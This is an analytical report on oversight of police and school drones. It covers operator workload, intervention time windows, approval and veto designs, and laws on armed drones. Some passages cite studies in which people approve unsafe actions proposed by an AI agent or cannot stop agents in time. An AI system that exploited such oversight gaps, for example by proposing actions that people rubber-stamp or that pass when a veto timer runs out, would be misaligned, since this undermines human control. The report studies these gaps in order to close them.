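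The most detailed federal study of the question is also about security patrols. Ljungren (2023) put the theoretical limit for one firm's security mission at six drones per operator in *Final Report for Piloting Multiple, Simultaneous UAS BVLOS*, which describes her company's work for the FAA. Crews then flew six at once, first in a simulator and later at an airport in New York State, and all met the mission's goals. Unplanned air traffic added to the operators' workload, but the team judged it manageable and safe. The team assessed the crews with a workload questionnaire, observers, interviews and recordings. These methods can show whether operators feel overloaded and fly safely, but an operator who feels comfortable may still miss a phone in somebody's hand.

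### What Part 108 would change

The FAA's proposed Part 108 rule for routine BVLOS flight would move further from having one pilot fly one aircraft. It would replace the pilot with a flight coordinator, who monitors flights, and an operations supervisor, who is responsible for overall safety. Neither would need a traditional pilot certificate, and the organisation would become responsible for training, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*.

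The FAA's proposal does not appear to set a fixed ratio of drones to coordinators. *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) summarises the limit as no more aircraft than a coordinator can safely manage in both normal and emergency conditions. The FAA would evaluate plans to fly several drones case by case, according to Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. Emergencies matter because a coordinator who can handle four drones on a quiet afternoon may be able to handle only one when something goes wrong.

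The coordinator would also have less direct control. According to Commercial UAV News, the coordinator could intervene if problems arose, but nobody would have physical control of the aircraft. DLA Piper (2025) reported that industry groups objected that the proposal effectively rules out traditional manual piloting, since coordinators would give high-level commands through automated systems. A police operator might not lose much, because a command to circle a man at 50 metres may give a better view of his hands than flying by stick. But it would be a problem if the software had no command for a manoeuvre the operator needed, such as dropping below a tree branch.

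The rule is not yet final. The FAA sent it for White House review on 10 July 2026, and Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, noted that its contents were not public. Ryan reports that Congress set a deadline of 7 December for the final version. The final text may differ from the proposal on both ratios and manual control. The rule may also have little immediate effect on police because, according to Nilsson's summary, it does not cover operators who fly under Part 91. She also expects existing waivers to expire eventually and their holders to move to the new rule.

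### How many drones one person can attend to

Robotics researchers estimate how many machines one person can manage with a measure called fan-out, which Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed in 2003:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a drone can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to restore that performance. If each drone can go 60 seconds without attention and then needs 20 seconds of it, one operator can handle 60 ÷ 20 + 1 = 4 drones, a number called the fan-out. While the first drone runs unattended for 60 seconds, the operator can give 20 seconds to each of the other three.

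Four drones is the maximum, and it requires that they need attention one after another, with no overlap. Each drone needs attention for 20 of every 80 seconds, or a quarter of the time, which leaves the operator no spare time. Drones over emergency calls won't follow such a sequence, so suppose instead that each needs attention a quarter of the time at random, independently of the others. When one drone needs attention, the chance that none of the other three does is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%, so there is a 58% chance that at least one other drone needs the operator too.

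| Drones per operator | Chance that another drone needs attention when one does | Share of all time when two or more need it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 6% |
| 3 | 44% | 16% |
| 4 | 58% | 26% |

If a drone needs attention while the operator is busy with another, it will wait about ten seconds on average, and longer if a third is already waiting. That delay is harmless if the drone is watching a parked car, but it is too long in an encounter like the Petit shooting, where the sergeant fired about three seconds after the order to drop the object.

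The table probably understates the problem, because emergencies cluster. One shooting can produce several 911 calls, a gunshot alert and two people running in different directions. A gust of wind or a failed mobile network affects every drone in the area at once, and a low-flying helicopter may force them all to descend. If the drones run the same software, heavy rain may cause errors on all of them.

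Suppose a city is busy 20% of the time, and each drone needs attention 65% of the time when the city is busy and 15% when it is quiet. Each drone then needs attention 25% of the time on average. But when one drone needs the operator, the chance that at least one of the other three does too is 68%, compared with 58% if demand were a constant 25%. The chance that all three do is about 14%, compared with under 2%. Measuring the average workload, or running a trial on an ordinary day, would reveal little of this.

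Switching between drones takes time as well. An operator who returns to a drone after a minute away has to work out again who is who and what has changed. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added such delays to the fan-out calculation in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008). In their simulation of one person managing several drones, the estimated capacity fell by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. Even with a highly automated system that needed the person only for exceptions, it fell by 36%. A 36% cut would reduce the four drones in the example above to between two and three.

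### Whether automation frees the operator to watch

Skydio replies that this treats flying as the operator's main job, when automation has largely taken it over. The software plans routes around buildings, lands a drone that loses its connection, and keeps drones apart. Charlton, in *Multi-Drone Operations*, argues that the operator can then concentrate on the incident. She reports that Skydio's systems had automatically kept drones from conflicting more than 4,500 times by February 2026, with no reported failures. She accepts that "the model breaks" if extra drones add work faster than the system can remove it.

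Much of this is persuasive. Software that flies the drone could free the operator to watch, much as a second person does in Miami Beach. Automation also helps in emergencies that affect every drone at once. If a helicopter approaches, Skydio's operator can order all four drones to descend with one click.

But an operator cannot interpret four scenes with a single command. Automation lets an operator neglect the flying for longer, perhaps for many minutes, but it does not let them look away any longer from a man whom officers are about to confront. If the operator can look away from him for only two seconds, and needs 20 seconds to understand and describe a scene, the fan-out is 2 ÷ 20 + 1, or 1.1. The same operator with the same equipment might be able to supervise four drones in flight but only one confrontation.

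The number of scenes an operator has to follow matters more than the number of drones. Charlton's examples include a fresh drone that relieves one with a low battery over the same call. The operator still has one scene to follow, and the automation probably helps. In another example, two drones watch the outside and inside of one building. This is harder because the operator has two pictures to watch, but they concern the same people and the same officers. In a third, a second drone goes to a different call nearby, "when workload and policy allow". The operator then has to divide attention between strangers in two places, and two groups of officers may need answers at the same moment.

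A simulator experiment could settle most of the dispute. Researchers would randomly assign operators to fly one drone manually, supervise one automated drone, or supervise four automated drones on separate calls. In each session, the video would show at a known moment, shortly before officers arrived, that a reported gun was actually a phone. The researchers would record whether operators noticed, how many seconds they took to send a correction, and whether officers received it in time. If operators with one automated drone did better than those flying manually, Skydio would be right that automation frees attention. If operators with four automated drones did as well as those flying manually, Skydio would also be right that departments can safely use the freed attention for more calls. Some sessions would need overlapping calls, because evenly spaced calls would hide the main risk.

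Departments that already have permission could collect weaker evidence from real flights by recording how many scenes an operator was responsible for each time the operator sent or corrected a description. Corrections might come later when the operator had two scenes open, but the second scene might not be the cause, because busy nights differ from quiet ones in other ways too. Until such evidence exists, a sensible limit would be one operator for each scene that officers are approaching, however many drones are in the air. An operator with two calls open would hand one to a colleague before officers arrived. If no colleague was free, the operator would tell the officers on that call that nobody was watching the video.

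## Designing the time in which an operator can intervene

Even an operator watching only one scene needs enough time to stop a mistake. Designers largely set that time in advance when they choose when the software announces an action, how long it waits for a response and what it does if none comes. Before the system flies, they can also estimate how often an operator would be able to intervene in time.

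### Working back from the point of no return

To calculate the intervention window, the designer takes the time from the first visible sign of a mistake to the moment after which nobody can undo the action, such as when a drone releases a medical kit or an officer acts on a report. The designer then subtracts the time a stop command takes to have its effect and the link delay in both directions, because the operator sees the picture late and the command then has to travel back.

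The times below are invented. In one case, a child walks under a drone that is about to drop a kit. In the other, a man the operator has reported as armed raises the object in his hand to his ear, and it is a phone.

| | Stopping the drop | Correcting the report |
|---|---|---|
| From the first sign of the mistake to the point of no return | 12 s | 20 s |
| Delay in the picture | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Getting the command or message through | 0.5 s | 5 s, waiting for a clear channel |
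| Time to take effect | 1 s, for the release to lock | 4.5 s, to say it and for the officer to take it in |
| Intervention window | 10 s | 10 s |

The radio correction starts with eight more seconds, but stopping an officer takes longer than stopping a machine, and that uses up all eight. A moving drone also needs time to stop. From 35 miles an hour, braking at an assumed 5 metres per second squared, it would take about three seconds and travel about 24 metres.

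Link delay varies with the equipment. *Varying Levels of Automation on UAS Operator Responses to Traffic Resolution Advisories* (Kenny and Fern) reports that a satellite connection can add up to two seconds. Police drones fly close to their base and normally use faster links, but departments do not seem to publish the delay. A department should measure it when the mobile network is congested, such as during a large public event, and use a high value in the calculation.

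The result can be negative, as in the altered taco shop call, where a more alert operator could not have helped. The department would have had to delay the point of no return, for instance by keeping the officers round the corner until the operator had watched the man longer.

### How long a person needs

To intervene, the operator has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and do it. NASA researchers time drone pilots' responses in similar stages. In *An Evaluation of Detect and Avoid (DAA) Displays for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Fern, Rorie and colleagues divide the response to an approaching aircraft into detecting the threat, working out a manoeuvre and carrying it out.

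The longest part of an intervention can be carrying it out. In *Utility of Visual and Auditory Warning Alerting for Traffic Avoidance* (Monk, Fern and colleagues, 2018), 15 pilots steered a simulated military drone through traffic. In the urgent encounters, the drone would come too close to another aircraft within 15 or 25 seconds. Pilots who got a red symbol and a spoken warning began entering a new course after 3.05 seconds on average, then needed another 5.01 seconds to finish and send it. Pilots who got only a milder caution took 12.64 seconds in all.

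Far more research exists on drivers who take back control from an automated car. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 papers on these takeovers. One analysis they cite covers 520 cases, in which mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72. In another, based on 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers, the average was only 1.14 seconds, though the drivers were probably trained testers. Most studies find a right-skewed distribution, in which many people respond quickly and a few take much longer. A designer who allows only for the average therefore gives the slower people too little time.

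The long tail of response times probably applies to drone operators too, but the number of seconds does not. A driver in these studies usually gets an alarm, sits in the vehicle and has an obvious response, such as braking. An operator who has misread a phone as a gun gets no alarm and may have to change their mind. Distance also makes it harder to intervene. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control for automated vehicles, cites researchers who consider it unsafe to expect a remote operator to take over a fast vehicle within seconds.

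Takeover time also ends at the driver's first deliberate input, when the danger may still be growing. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined 2,031 real takeovers in which the car was closing on the vehicle ahead. In 78.5% of them, the cars came nearer to a collision in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before. The window therefore has to include time for an intervention to take effect, though the finding doesn't show that taking over made matters worse, since drivers step in when a gap is already shrinking. Wang and Zhou also cite a study of unhurried takeovers, which lasted from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

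The experiment in *Mirror Eyes* (2025) more closely matches the operator's task. In it, 33 people watched a robot and told it to stop when they saw it making a mistake. In one condition they took 5.52 seconds on average (standard deviation 2.77 seconds), and individual times ranged from 2.45 to 12.73 seconds. Timing started when the robot began the action, so these figures include any time before the error became visible.

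Experienced operators do not necessarily respond faster. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people who knew a robot well gave it longer to resolve a problem before stepping in, while novices reacted to clear signs such as a robot stuck at a wall. A department would therefore do best to time its own operators in drills, from the first frame that shows the error until they send the stop or correction.

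### The chance of stopping a mistake

With a window and a distribution of response times, a designer can estimate how often a person will prevent a wrong action:

chance of stopping a wrong action = chance the person is fast enough × chance they recognise the error × chance the stop command works

Suppose the time an operator needs to respond follows a lognormal distribution, which has the long right tail reported in the driving studies. With a median of 6 seconds and a spread (sigma) of 0.5, about two-thirds of responses take between 3.6 and 9.9 seconds. Suppose also that the operator recognises 70% of errors and the stop command always works. These numbers are invented, although the spread is close to that of the people who stopped the robot (about 0.47, if their times were lognormal).

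For a ten-second window, ln(10 ÷ 6) ÷ 0.5 = 1.02. A standard normal distribution has 85% of its area below 1.02, so 85% of responses are fast enough. The operator then stops 0.85 × 0.70 × 1, or 59%, of wrong actions.

| Window | Fast enough | Stopped, at 70% recognition | Stopped, at 90% recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 36% | 25% | 32% |
| 10 s | 85% | 59% | 76% |
| 15 s | 97% | 68% | 87% |
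| 30 s | Nearly 100% | 70% | 90% |

Giving the operator 10 seconds instead of 5 more than doubles the share of errors they stop. More time after that adds little, because the operator will never stop the 30% of errors they do not recognise. An operator who recognises 90% of errors stops more of them with 10 seconds than one who recognises 70% stops with 30. Before lengthening a timer, a department therefore needs to know its operators' recognition rate, which it can measure only by testing them.

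A window set to the average response time, 6.8 seconds here, would be too short for 40% of responses. Including 95% of them would require about 13.7 seconds. Making responses faster helps as much as lengthening the window. If better controls halved the median response time to 3 seconds, a five-second window would work as well as a ten-second one does now, without adding any delay.

The formula uses a fixed recognition rate, which suits an error such as mistaking the BB gun in Denver for a rifle. When waiting may reveal what the object is, as it did outside the 7-Eleven, the recognition rate rises with the length of the window, so extra time helps more than the table shows.

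Each of the three factors fails in practice. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 failures of AI software agents. In 60 of them, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop the action in time. In another 42, they tried to stop it or take over but did not regain control. Another category covers errors that nobody noticed before they did damage. Because the sample includes only failures, these counts do not show how often oversight works.

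### Approval, veto and the alternatives

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a computer ignoring the person. *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, by Dekker and Woods, includes a later version of the list, in which approval mode is level five and veto mode is level six.

The table below uses the same invented response times and 70% recognition rate for both modes. It assumes that operators never reject a correct action, that they approve every error they fail to recognise, and that in approval mode the proposal lapses when the window closes.

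| Window | Veto: wrong actions stopped | Veto: right actions carried out | Approval: wrong actions stopped | Approval: right actions carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 25% | 100% | 89% | 36% |
| 10 s | 59% | 100% | 75% | 85% |
| 15 s | 68% | 100% | 71% | 97% |

The choice of mode matters most when the window is short. Approval mode then blocks most mistakes, but it also blocks most correct actions. By 15 seconds the two modes differ little, because nearly everyone has answered and the outcome depends on whether they recognised the error.

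Designers have other options as well, and can combine them.

| Arrangement | What speaks for it | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval mode | Nothing happens through neglect | People approve without checking, or too late | Approvals within a second, hardly any refusals, many lapsed proposals |
| Veto mode with a timer | The system still acts when waiting is dangerous | Silence counts as consent | Most actions start when the timer runs out, and some vetoes arrive just after |
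| Limits set in advance | They need no reaction time | Nobody foresaw the situation | Staff keep asking for exceptions, or harm occurs inside the limits |
| Staged action with pauses | It creates a window before the irreversible step | The pause becomes a formality, or events do not wait | Nobody ever turns back at a pause |
| A second person's consent | It can catch one person's mistake | The second person copies the first, or answers late | The two never disagree, or actions lapse while one waits for the other |
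| Safe default, such as hovering or withdrawing | It limits harm when nobody answers | The default does harm of its own | Drones often hover unattended, or lose the person they were watching |

People who must approve each action can let errors through even when they are in no hurry. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions that an AI agent proposed, such as sending a file. Half of the 960 proposals were unsafe because they broke the user's instructions. Volunteers who saw only a description of the next step approved 55% of the unsafe proposals and took a median of 16.3 seconds per decision.

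Many of these actions looked harmless by themselves. In one scenario, the agent asked to send a report to an auditor whom the user had approved. The user had said to send only totals, but several steps earlier the agent had copied raw invoice data into the report. A drone operator could face the same problem if software asks whether to follow a car. The car on the screen may match the request even though the software misread the number plate that started the search. To catch this error, the operator needs to see the plate image along with the question.

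The best case for **veto mode** is avoiding a collision, when doing nothing may mean a crash. Kenny and Fern tested this with six pilots in a simulator. When a collision alert came, a box offered a change of altitude that the pilot could accept or reject. If the pilot didn't answer within five seconds, the software made the change. Pilots answered in 3.45 seconds on average. When they had to enter the change themselves, they took 10.75 seconds with one set of controls and 12.20 with another that was meant to be quick.

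But the software's proposal always followed the alert correctly, so the experiment shows only that people can press a button within five seconds, not that they can catch a bad proposal in that time. The number of timers matters too. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), one person supervising several drones reported having time to read the details for only one of them. If three veto timers had been running, two would have expired before anyone read the proposal.

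An operator with a veto may also hesitate to use it. Dekker and Woods presented air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers with imaginary incidents from a future in which controllers would intervene only in exceptional cases. They found that controllers would have too little evidence to justify intervening early, and that by the time the evidence was clear, they would be taking over a situation that was already getting worse. A drone operator who half suspects that the software is following the wrong man has the same problem.

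A veto that is easy to reverse eases this dilemma. People tend to avoid an emergency stop if restarting the system is slow or costly, according to *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026). The paper proposes a temporary pause that the person or the system can end at once. For a camera drone following someone, a pause could mean holding its distance and keeping them in view while the operator checks, so an operator who pauses it by mistake loses very little.

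A department can program limits in advance, such as a minimum height over people or areas the drone may not enter. Whoever sets a limit has days to think about it, and the drone applies it without waiting for anyone. *GURU* (2026) argues for a similar division of work in teams of aircraft, in which people set the aims and constraints, deal with exceptions and authorise actions, while the aircraft handle movements that are too fast for human input. This works for things the drone can measure, such as height and position, but nobody can program a drone never to mistake a phone for a gun.

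**Staged action.** A drone carrying a medical kit could stop above the drop point, show the operator the ground below and wait for a final decision. Officers can also work in stages, as they did in Aurora when they met beside the petrol station before they approached. But the situation does not always allow a pause, and the officers had no chance for another once Balle-Mason ran at them.

Requiring a second person's consent catches more errors if the two people make different mistakes. If each recognises 70% of errors, together they will miss only 9% when their mistakes are independent, but 30% when they are fooled by the same pictures. Asking for consent also takes time. In the experiment by Monk and colleagues, pilots were supposed to consult an air traffic controller before manoeuvring if there was time. Of the 79 times pilots let their drone get too close to another aircraft, 60 happened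 because they had consulted the controller when they should have turned at once.

Pilots consulted first in 76% of urgent encounters when their display showed only the caution, compared with 12% when it showed the full warning. A drone system that requires a colleague's consent should therefore show the operator how much time is left and when it is too late to ask.

**Safe default.** If an operator stops answering, it will often be better for the drone to back away while keeping the person in view than to hover close, and a drone with a kit should hold on to it. Stopping is not always safe. A hovering drone uses up its battery and may distract or frighten the person below. Dmitri Hochstatter pointed his pistol at one. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) discusses a similar problem with automated cars that stop when they cannot cope and then take up the time of first responders, who have more urgent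 work.

None of this protects the relay of information to officers, because software that can cancel a drop still cannot make an officer forget the word "gun". The equivalent of a safe default has to be a rule that officers treat an object as unidentified, and wait where they can, if nobody has confirmed what the person is holding or the operator no longer answers.

### What to show the operator first

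A screen could show an enlarged image of the man's hand and have the operator choose "phone", "gun" or "cannot tell" before revealing the software's label, so that the label does not influence the operator's judgement.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar order with 35 clinicians, who had limited time to decide whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. A simulated AI summarised the findings as they came in and in some cases added a recommendation at the end. When clinicians received both, their odds of deciding correctly were 1.8 times as high as without AI. The summary alone did not clearly improve their decisions.

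Late recommendations corrected more judgements than they spoiled. Clinicians who had already chosen a wrong answer switched to the right one in 15 of 66 cases after seeing a correct recommendation. Those who had chosen the right answer gave it up in only 2 of 31 cases after seeing a wrong recommendation. However, in about a third of the cases with a recommendation, the clinician had moved on before it appeared, so a label shown last may arrive too late to be used.

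The "cannot tell" button matters because people are less willing to admit doubt when a machine advises them. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to answer about 35% of the time without AI advice but only 1% of the time with it. Paying people for accuracy raised the rate with advice to 7%. An operator who sees the word "handgun" on the screen before judging the image may never consider telling officers that the object is unidentified.

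Showing the evidence first takes longer. Mastrianni and colleagues report that in an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when the AI's advice came before their own decision. If operators have only three seconds, a department may have to show the label at once. It should then accept that the software is making the identification and judge its error rate accordingly.

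More evidence also takes longer to read. Hossain and colleagues showed some volunteers the user's original instructions, the exact action and a one-sentence account of its combined effect, with links to the earlier steps behind it. These volunteers approved 24.2% of the unsafe actions, compared with 55% without this display. But their median decision took 33.2 seconds, about twice as long, and they approved slightly fewer of the safe actions (85.8% instead of 91.7%). Volunteers who saw a plain log of the same facts approved 32.5% of the unsafe actions, and the difference from 24.2% may be due to chance.

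In veto mode, the richer display would help only if the window were long enough. If decision times in both groups had the same spread as in the invented example, a 15-second window would let volunteers with the bare prompt stop about 20% of unsafe actions, and those with the richer display only 4%, because most of them would still be reading. With a 60-second window, volunteers would stop 45% with the bare prompt and 67% with the richer display.

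Extra information can also save time if it reduces the operator's work. Fern and colleagues found that 12 military drone pilots responded faster to approaching aircraft with an advanced display than with a basic one. At a drone desk, showing a cropped image of the man's hands beside the caller's exact words might save the operator from searching for either.

### When delay costs lives

The main objection to these pauses is that delay can also kill people. Someone whose heart has stopped needs a defibrillator quickly, and a person under attack needs officers quickly. Some drones designed for schools are meant to reach an attacker within about 15 seconds, so a 15-second review would double that time. If a department counts the mistakes its pauses prevent but not the harm the delay causes, it will make its timers too long.

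A designer can compare the two errors by asking how much worse a wrong action must be than a delayed correct one to justify the extra time. Suppose the system proposes 1,000 actions, 100 of them wrong, and every action waits until the veto timer runs out. Each five seconds added to the timer then delays 900 correct actions to stop a few more wrong ones.

| Change in the timer | More wrong actions stopped | How many times worse than a five-second delay a wrong action must be |
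|---|---|---|
| From 5 to 10 s | 34 | About 26 |
| From 10 to 15 s | 8 | About 110 |
| From 15 to 20 s | 2 | About 500 |

The time allowed for an operator to intervene depends on the task. Suppose a five-second delay in delivering a defibrillator lowers the patient's chance of survival by 0.5 percentage points, and dropping it in the wrong place has a 5% chance of killing somebody. A wrong drop is then ten times as bad as the delay, and the timer should stay at five seconds or less.

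Now suppose officers are waiting out of sight of a man who reportedly has a gun but is threatening nobody. If they approach and the report is false, he has a 2% chance of being killed, while each five more seconds of waiting raise the risk of a death by 0.02 percentage points. The mistake is therefore 100 times as bad as a five-second delay, which justifies waiting ten seconds but not quite fifteen. If he is already shooting at people, a five-second delay could easily be as harmful as the mistake, and officers should not wait for the operator. These figures are invented too, and real ones will be uncertain, but a department can check whether its choice would change if they were several times higher or lower.

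If only 10 of the 1,000 actions were wrong, a mistake would have to be about 290 times as bad as the delay to justify even lengthening the wait from 5 to 10 seconds. The case for making everyone wait is therefore weaker when the software is very reliable, unless the rare mistake is catastrophic.

Too much time to intervene can also make people perform worse. Liang and colleagues found that drivers take over from automated cars better with some time to spare but worse with too much, partly because they may dismiss an early request as a false alarm. The studies the paper compares recommend 5 to 15 seconds in total, which leaves an average of 6 seconds beyond the 2.65 seconds that drivers took to respond. A drone operator who gets a minute for every routine proposal may likewise learn to stop paying attention.

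Designers can reduce delays without shortening the window. An operator who is sure an action is right should be able to release it early. With the response times in the example, a 15-second timer would then delay right actions by about 6.7 seconds on average. Better still, the operator can review the action while the drone is flying, as with gunshot alerts. If a drone takes 90 seconds to deliver a defibrillator, the software can propose a landing spot from a map at take-off, and the operator can spend the flight checking it and asking the caller whether anyone is standing there. Only a final check of the ground has to wait until the drone is overhead.

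## Using force through a drone

When a drone itself sprays or strikes someone, no officer has a chance to look again before the operator's mistake does harm.

Very few American police drones can use force. Washington's Metropolitan Police Department bans even non-lethal weapons on its drones, and there appear to be no published cases of American police firing a weapon from a drone at a person. The most developed system belongs to a private company, which installs its drones in schools.

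### What the law allows

Federal law prohibits flying a drone armed with a "dangerous weapon", meaning anything used for, or readily capable of, causing death or serious injury. Justin Marston, whose company makes the school drones, argued in *Pepper Spray Drones in Schools* (Magill, 2025) that this permits less-lethal weapons such as pepper spray. Matthew Guariglia of EFF could not see how arming police drones could be legal, according to 404 Media's *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones*. The definition is open to dispute because a Taser can cause serious injury, even though it usually doesn't. The rule also does not apply indoors, since the FAA does not regulate flights inside buildings.

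North Dakota became the first well-known exception among the states in 2015, partly by accident. Its bill originally banned all weapons on police drones, but an amendment limited the ban to lethal weapons. That left police free to use Tasers, pepper spray and rubber bullets, according to Route Fifty's *North Dakota* (2015). Legislators proposed closing the gap in 2019 through *House Bill No. 1231*, but the change never became law.

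Under the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1613* (2025), police may use a less-lethal weapon on a drone only if a person controls it remotely and it cannot activate autonomously. Before authorising any force, an agency must also adopt a policy that names who may approve it. Lethal weapons on drones remain illegal.

This rules out veto mode but does not require the person who fires to have a clear picture or enough time to study it. An operator who presses a button half a second after the software marks a target would probably comply. An earlier draft, printed in the North Dakota House Judiciary Committee's *2025 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2025), had two further requirements for deadly force: a supervisor's approval, except in emergencies that made this unreasonable, and a report to the attorney general within 24 hours naming everyone involved in the decision. The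 final law contains neither.

Since June 2023, Illinois has prohibited police from putting any lethal or non-lethal weapon on a drone, including irritants and projectiles, under the Illinois General Assembly's *Use of weapons* (2023). Maine, Nevada, North Carolina, Oregon, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin had bans of some kind by 2017, and Florida followed later that year, according to The Verge Today's *Illinois drone weapons facial recognition law*. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have outlawed armed robotic devices with no exception for police, according to Police Magazine's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Prohibit Police Use of Weaponized Drones* (2024).

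Cities have made their own rules, some of which are easy to change. San Francisco reversed its policy in 2022 and barred police from using deadly force through robots. EFF considers this ban too narrow and wants such bans to extend to drones and to the use of pepper spray and Tasers.

In New Orleans, the police department's 2024 drone manual banned all weapons. A version dated 21 June 2026 allowed them with written approval from the superintendent of police. Three days later, the city council voted 4–3 to expand the DFR programme in the French Quarter, after police assured it that the drones would not be armed. A local activist group noticed the new wording and began calling council members. The manual disappeared from the department's website on 30 June, and the version dated 1 July bans weapons and hazardous materials.

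The ban therefore stands, and the department told 404 Media that the earlier text was only a draft. But the department rewrote the rule twice within two weeks without a public vote. The draft, as 404 Media describes it, dealt with who could approve fitting a weapon, which is a separate decision from firing one. An operator might have only seconds to decide whether to fire.

A bill in Congress would create an FAA pilot programme for police drones with non-lethal weapons, such as Tasers, and a streamlined approval process for SWAT teams facing a gunman or a hostage-taker, according to the Office of Senator Jim Justice, its Senate sponsor. The sponsor's summary does not mention who would decide to fire, or what the operator would need to see first. The Senate version, U.S. Congress' *Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2026* (2026), was introduced on 15 April 2026. Congress Docket's *Deescalation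 Drone Pilot Program Act of 2026* (2026) lists its referral to the Commerce Committee that day as the last action. Representatives had introduced a House version in May 2025.

Manufacturers' policies also matter while the law remains patchy. Skydio, which supplies many DFR programmes, promised in 2020 not to put weapons on its drones. In June 2026 its chief executive, Adam Bry, said that the promise had been partly a mistake and that the people risking their lives should decide how to use the drones. EFF concludes that Skydio will no longer restrict its customers. That may be right, but Bry was answering a question about the military and did not announce an armed drone for police.

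### Axon's Taser drone

A narrow proposal for remote force can widen quickly, as happened at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras. Its ethics board of outside advisers spent more than a year considering a small trial of Taser-equipped drones. Police would have used them only where a drone might spare an officer from firing a gun. In spring 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the trial, but specified the controls it wanted if Axon went ahead anyway.

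On 2 June 2022, nine days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, linked to constant camera surveillance. Nine of the 12 members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they objected to the surveillance, Axon's failure to consult them, and the idea itself, which they thought had "no realistic chance" of solving mass shootings. Axon paused the project.

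The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* describes a January 2023 report in which the former members set out conditions for any such drone: accuracy and safety thresholds, approval by local lawmakers, and department policies on use. They also wanted a human, never the drone, to decide whether to use force.

A system can meet the last condition without giving that human a real choice. In a 2019 book, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, imagined a shooting at a daycare centre. Software detects the gunfire, a drone drops from its housing within a second, and its camera detects muzzle flashes. Police then fire the drone's Taser remotely, all within two seconds of the first shot. A human makes the decision, but the pilots Monk and colleagues tested took about three seconds to begin responding to a clear warning. Anyone acting within Smith's two seconds would be trusting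 the software, so its accuracy thresholds would matter far more than the human.

Axon told The Markup in September 2023 that it was still exploring the concept but had nothing for sale. By then it had bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of small drones, some of which can distract people with a bang as loud as a rifle shot.

### Campus Guardian Angel, step by step

Mithril Defense, a company in Austin, Texas, has taken up the idea of using drones to confront school shooters, but without the Taser. It sells the service as Campus Guardian Angel. The company's own operators, not the police, fly the drones from Austin over the internet.

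A response starts when a teacher presses a panic button or uses an app. According to DroneXL's *Mithril Defense Puts Pepper-Gel Drones in High School Hallways* (2026), a camera with weapon-detection software can also start one. Such software produces false alarms, which can also start a response. The alert goes to a control room, which the company staffs 24 hours a day. According to Blad's *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (2026), the crew includes five operators from competitive drone racing, along with former 911 dispatchers and SWAT officers. They navigate with a detailed 3D model of the building.

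The drones wait in boxes and launch in groups of three. Marston told The Washington Times (2025) that the company aims to respond in 5 seconds, confront the attacker in 15, and incapacitate him or at least reduce his ability to attack in 50. Von Quednow (2026), in *Drones are the latest buzzy tech aimed at stopping a school shooting*, gave about a minute for the last step.

| Time since the alert | What the company aims to do | What somebody has to judge |
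|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Receive the alarm | Is there really an attacker? |
| 5 s | Launch the drones | Where is he? |
| 15 s | Reach him | Is this the right person? |
| 15 to 50 s | Order him to surrender, then use force | Is he giving up, and who is near him? |
| 50 s | Have him incapacitated | When should the force stop? |

These are targets, not measured results. At 30 miles an hour, a drone could cover about 134 metres of straight corridor between launch and the 15-second mark. That distance helps explain why Deltona High School in Florida, with about 1,700 pupils, planned to install 39 drones.

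In *Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against active shooters* (Prieur, 2025), Marston explained that the operator first sounds a siren and orders the person to drop the gun and lie down. If he refuses, the operator covers him in pepper spray. If that fails, the operator flies the drone into him at 50 or 60 miles an hour, which Marston compared to a blow from a baseball bat. When somebody is already shooting, the operators skip the warning and go straight to pepper gel or impact, according to Dawn's *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026).

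The drones can break some windows but cannot open closed doors. Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant, told Blad that several teachers often press their alarm buttons at once, so the attacker may have moved on before anyone works out where he is. Marston replied that the crew can talk directly to the teachers who raised the alarm. That would help, but a conversation takes up much of a 15-second target.

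### Who authorises the force

The company has given different accounts of who decides whether to use force. In April 2025, Marston told Magill that the company was still working out when operators would use force and who would take responsibility. That November, The Washington Times reported that only a sworn officer of the school district could authorise force. By April 2026, according to DroneXL, the operators reserved the right to act on their own during an attack, though Marston said the company deferred to police in most cases.

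The last two accounts could both be true if, for example, an officer authorises force in advance for any confirmed shooting. The officer would then have approved a rule rather than the decision to spray a particular person. Asking the officer about each person by radio would take perhaps 15 or 20 seconds, including time to understand the question and answer it. There is time for this between the 15th and 50th seconds if the attacker has not fired, but not when the operator uses force on arrival.

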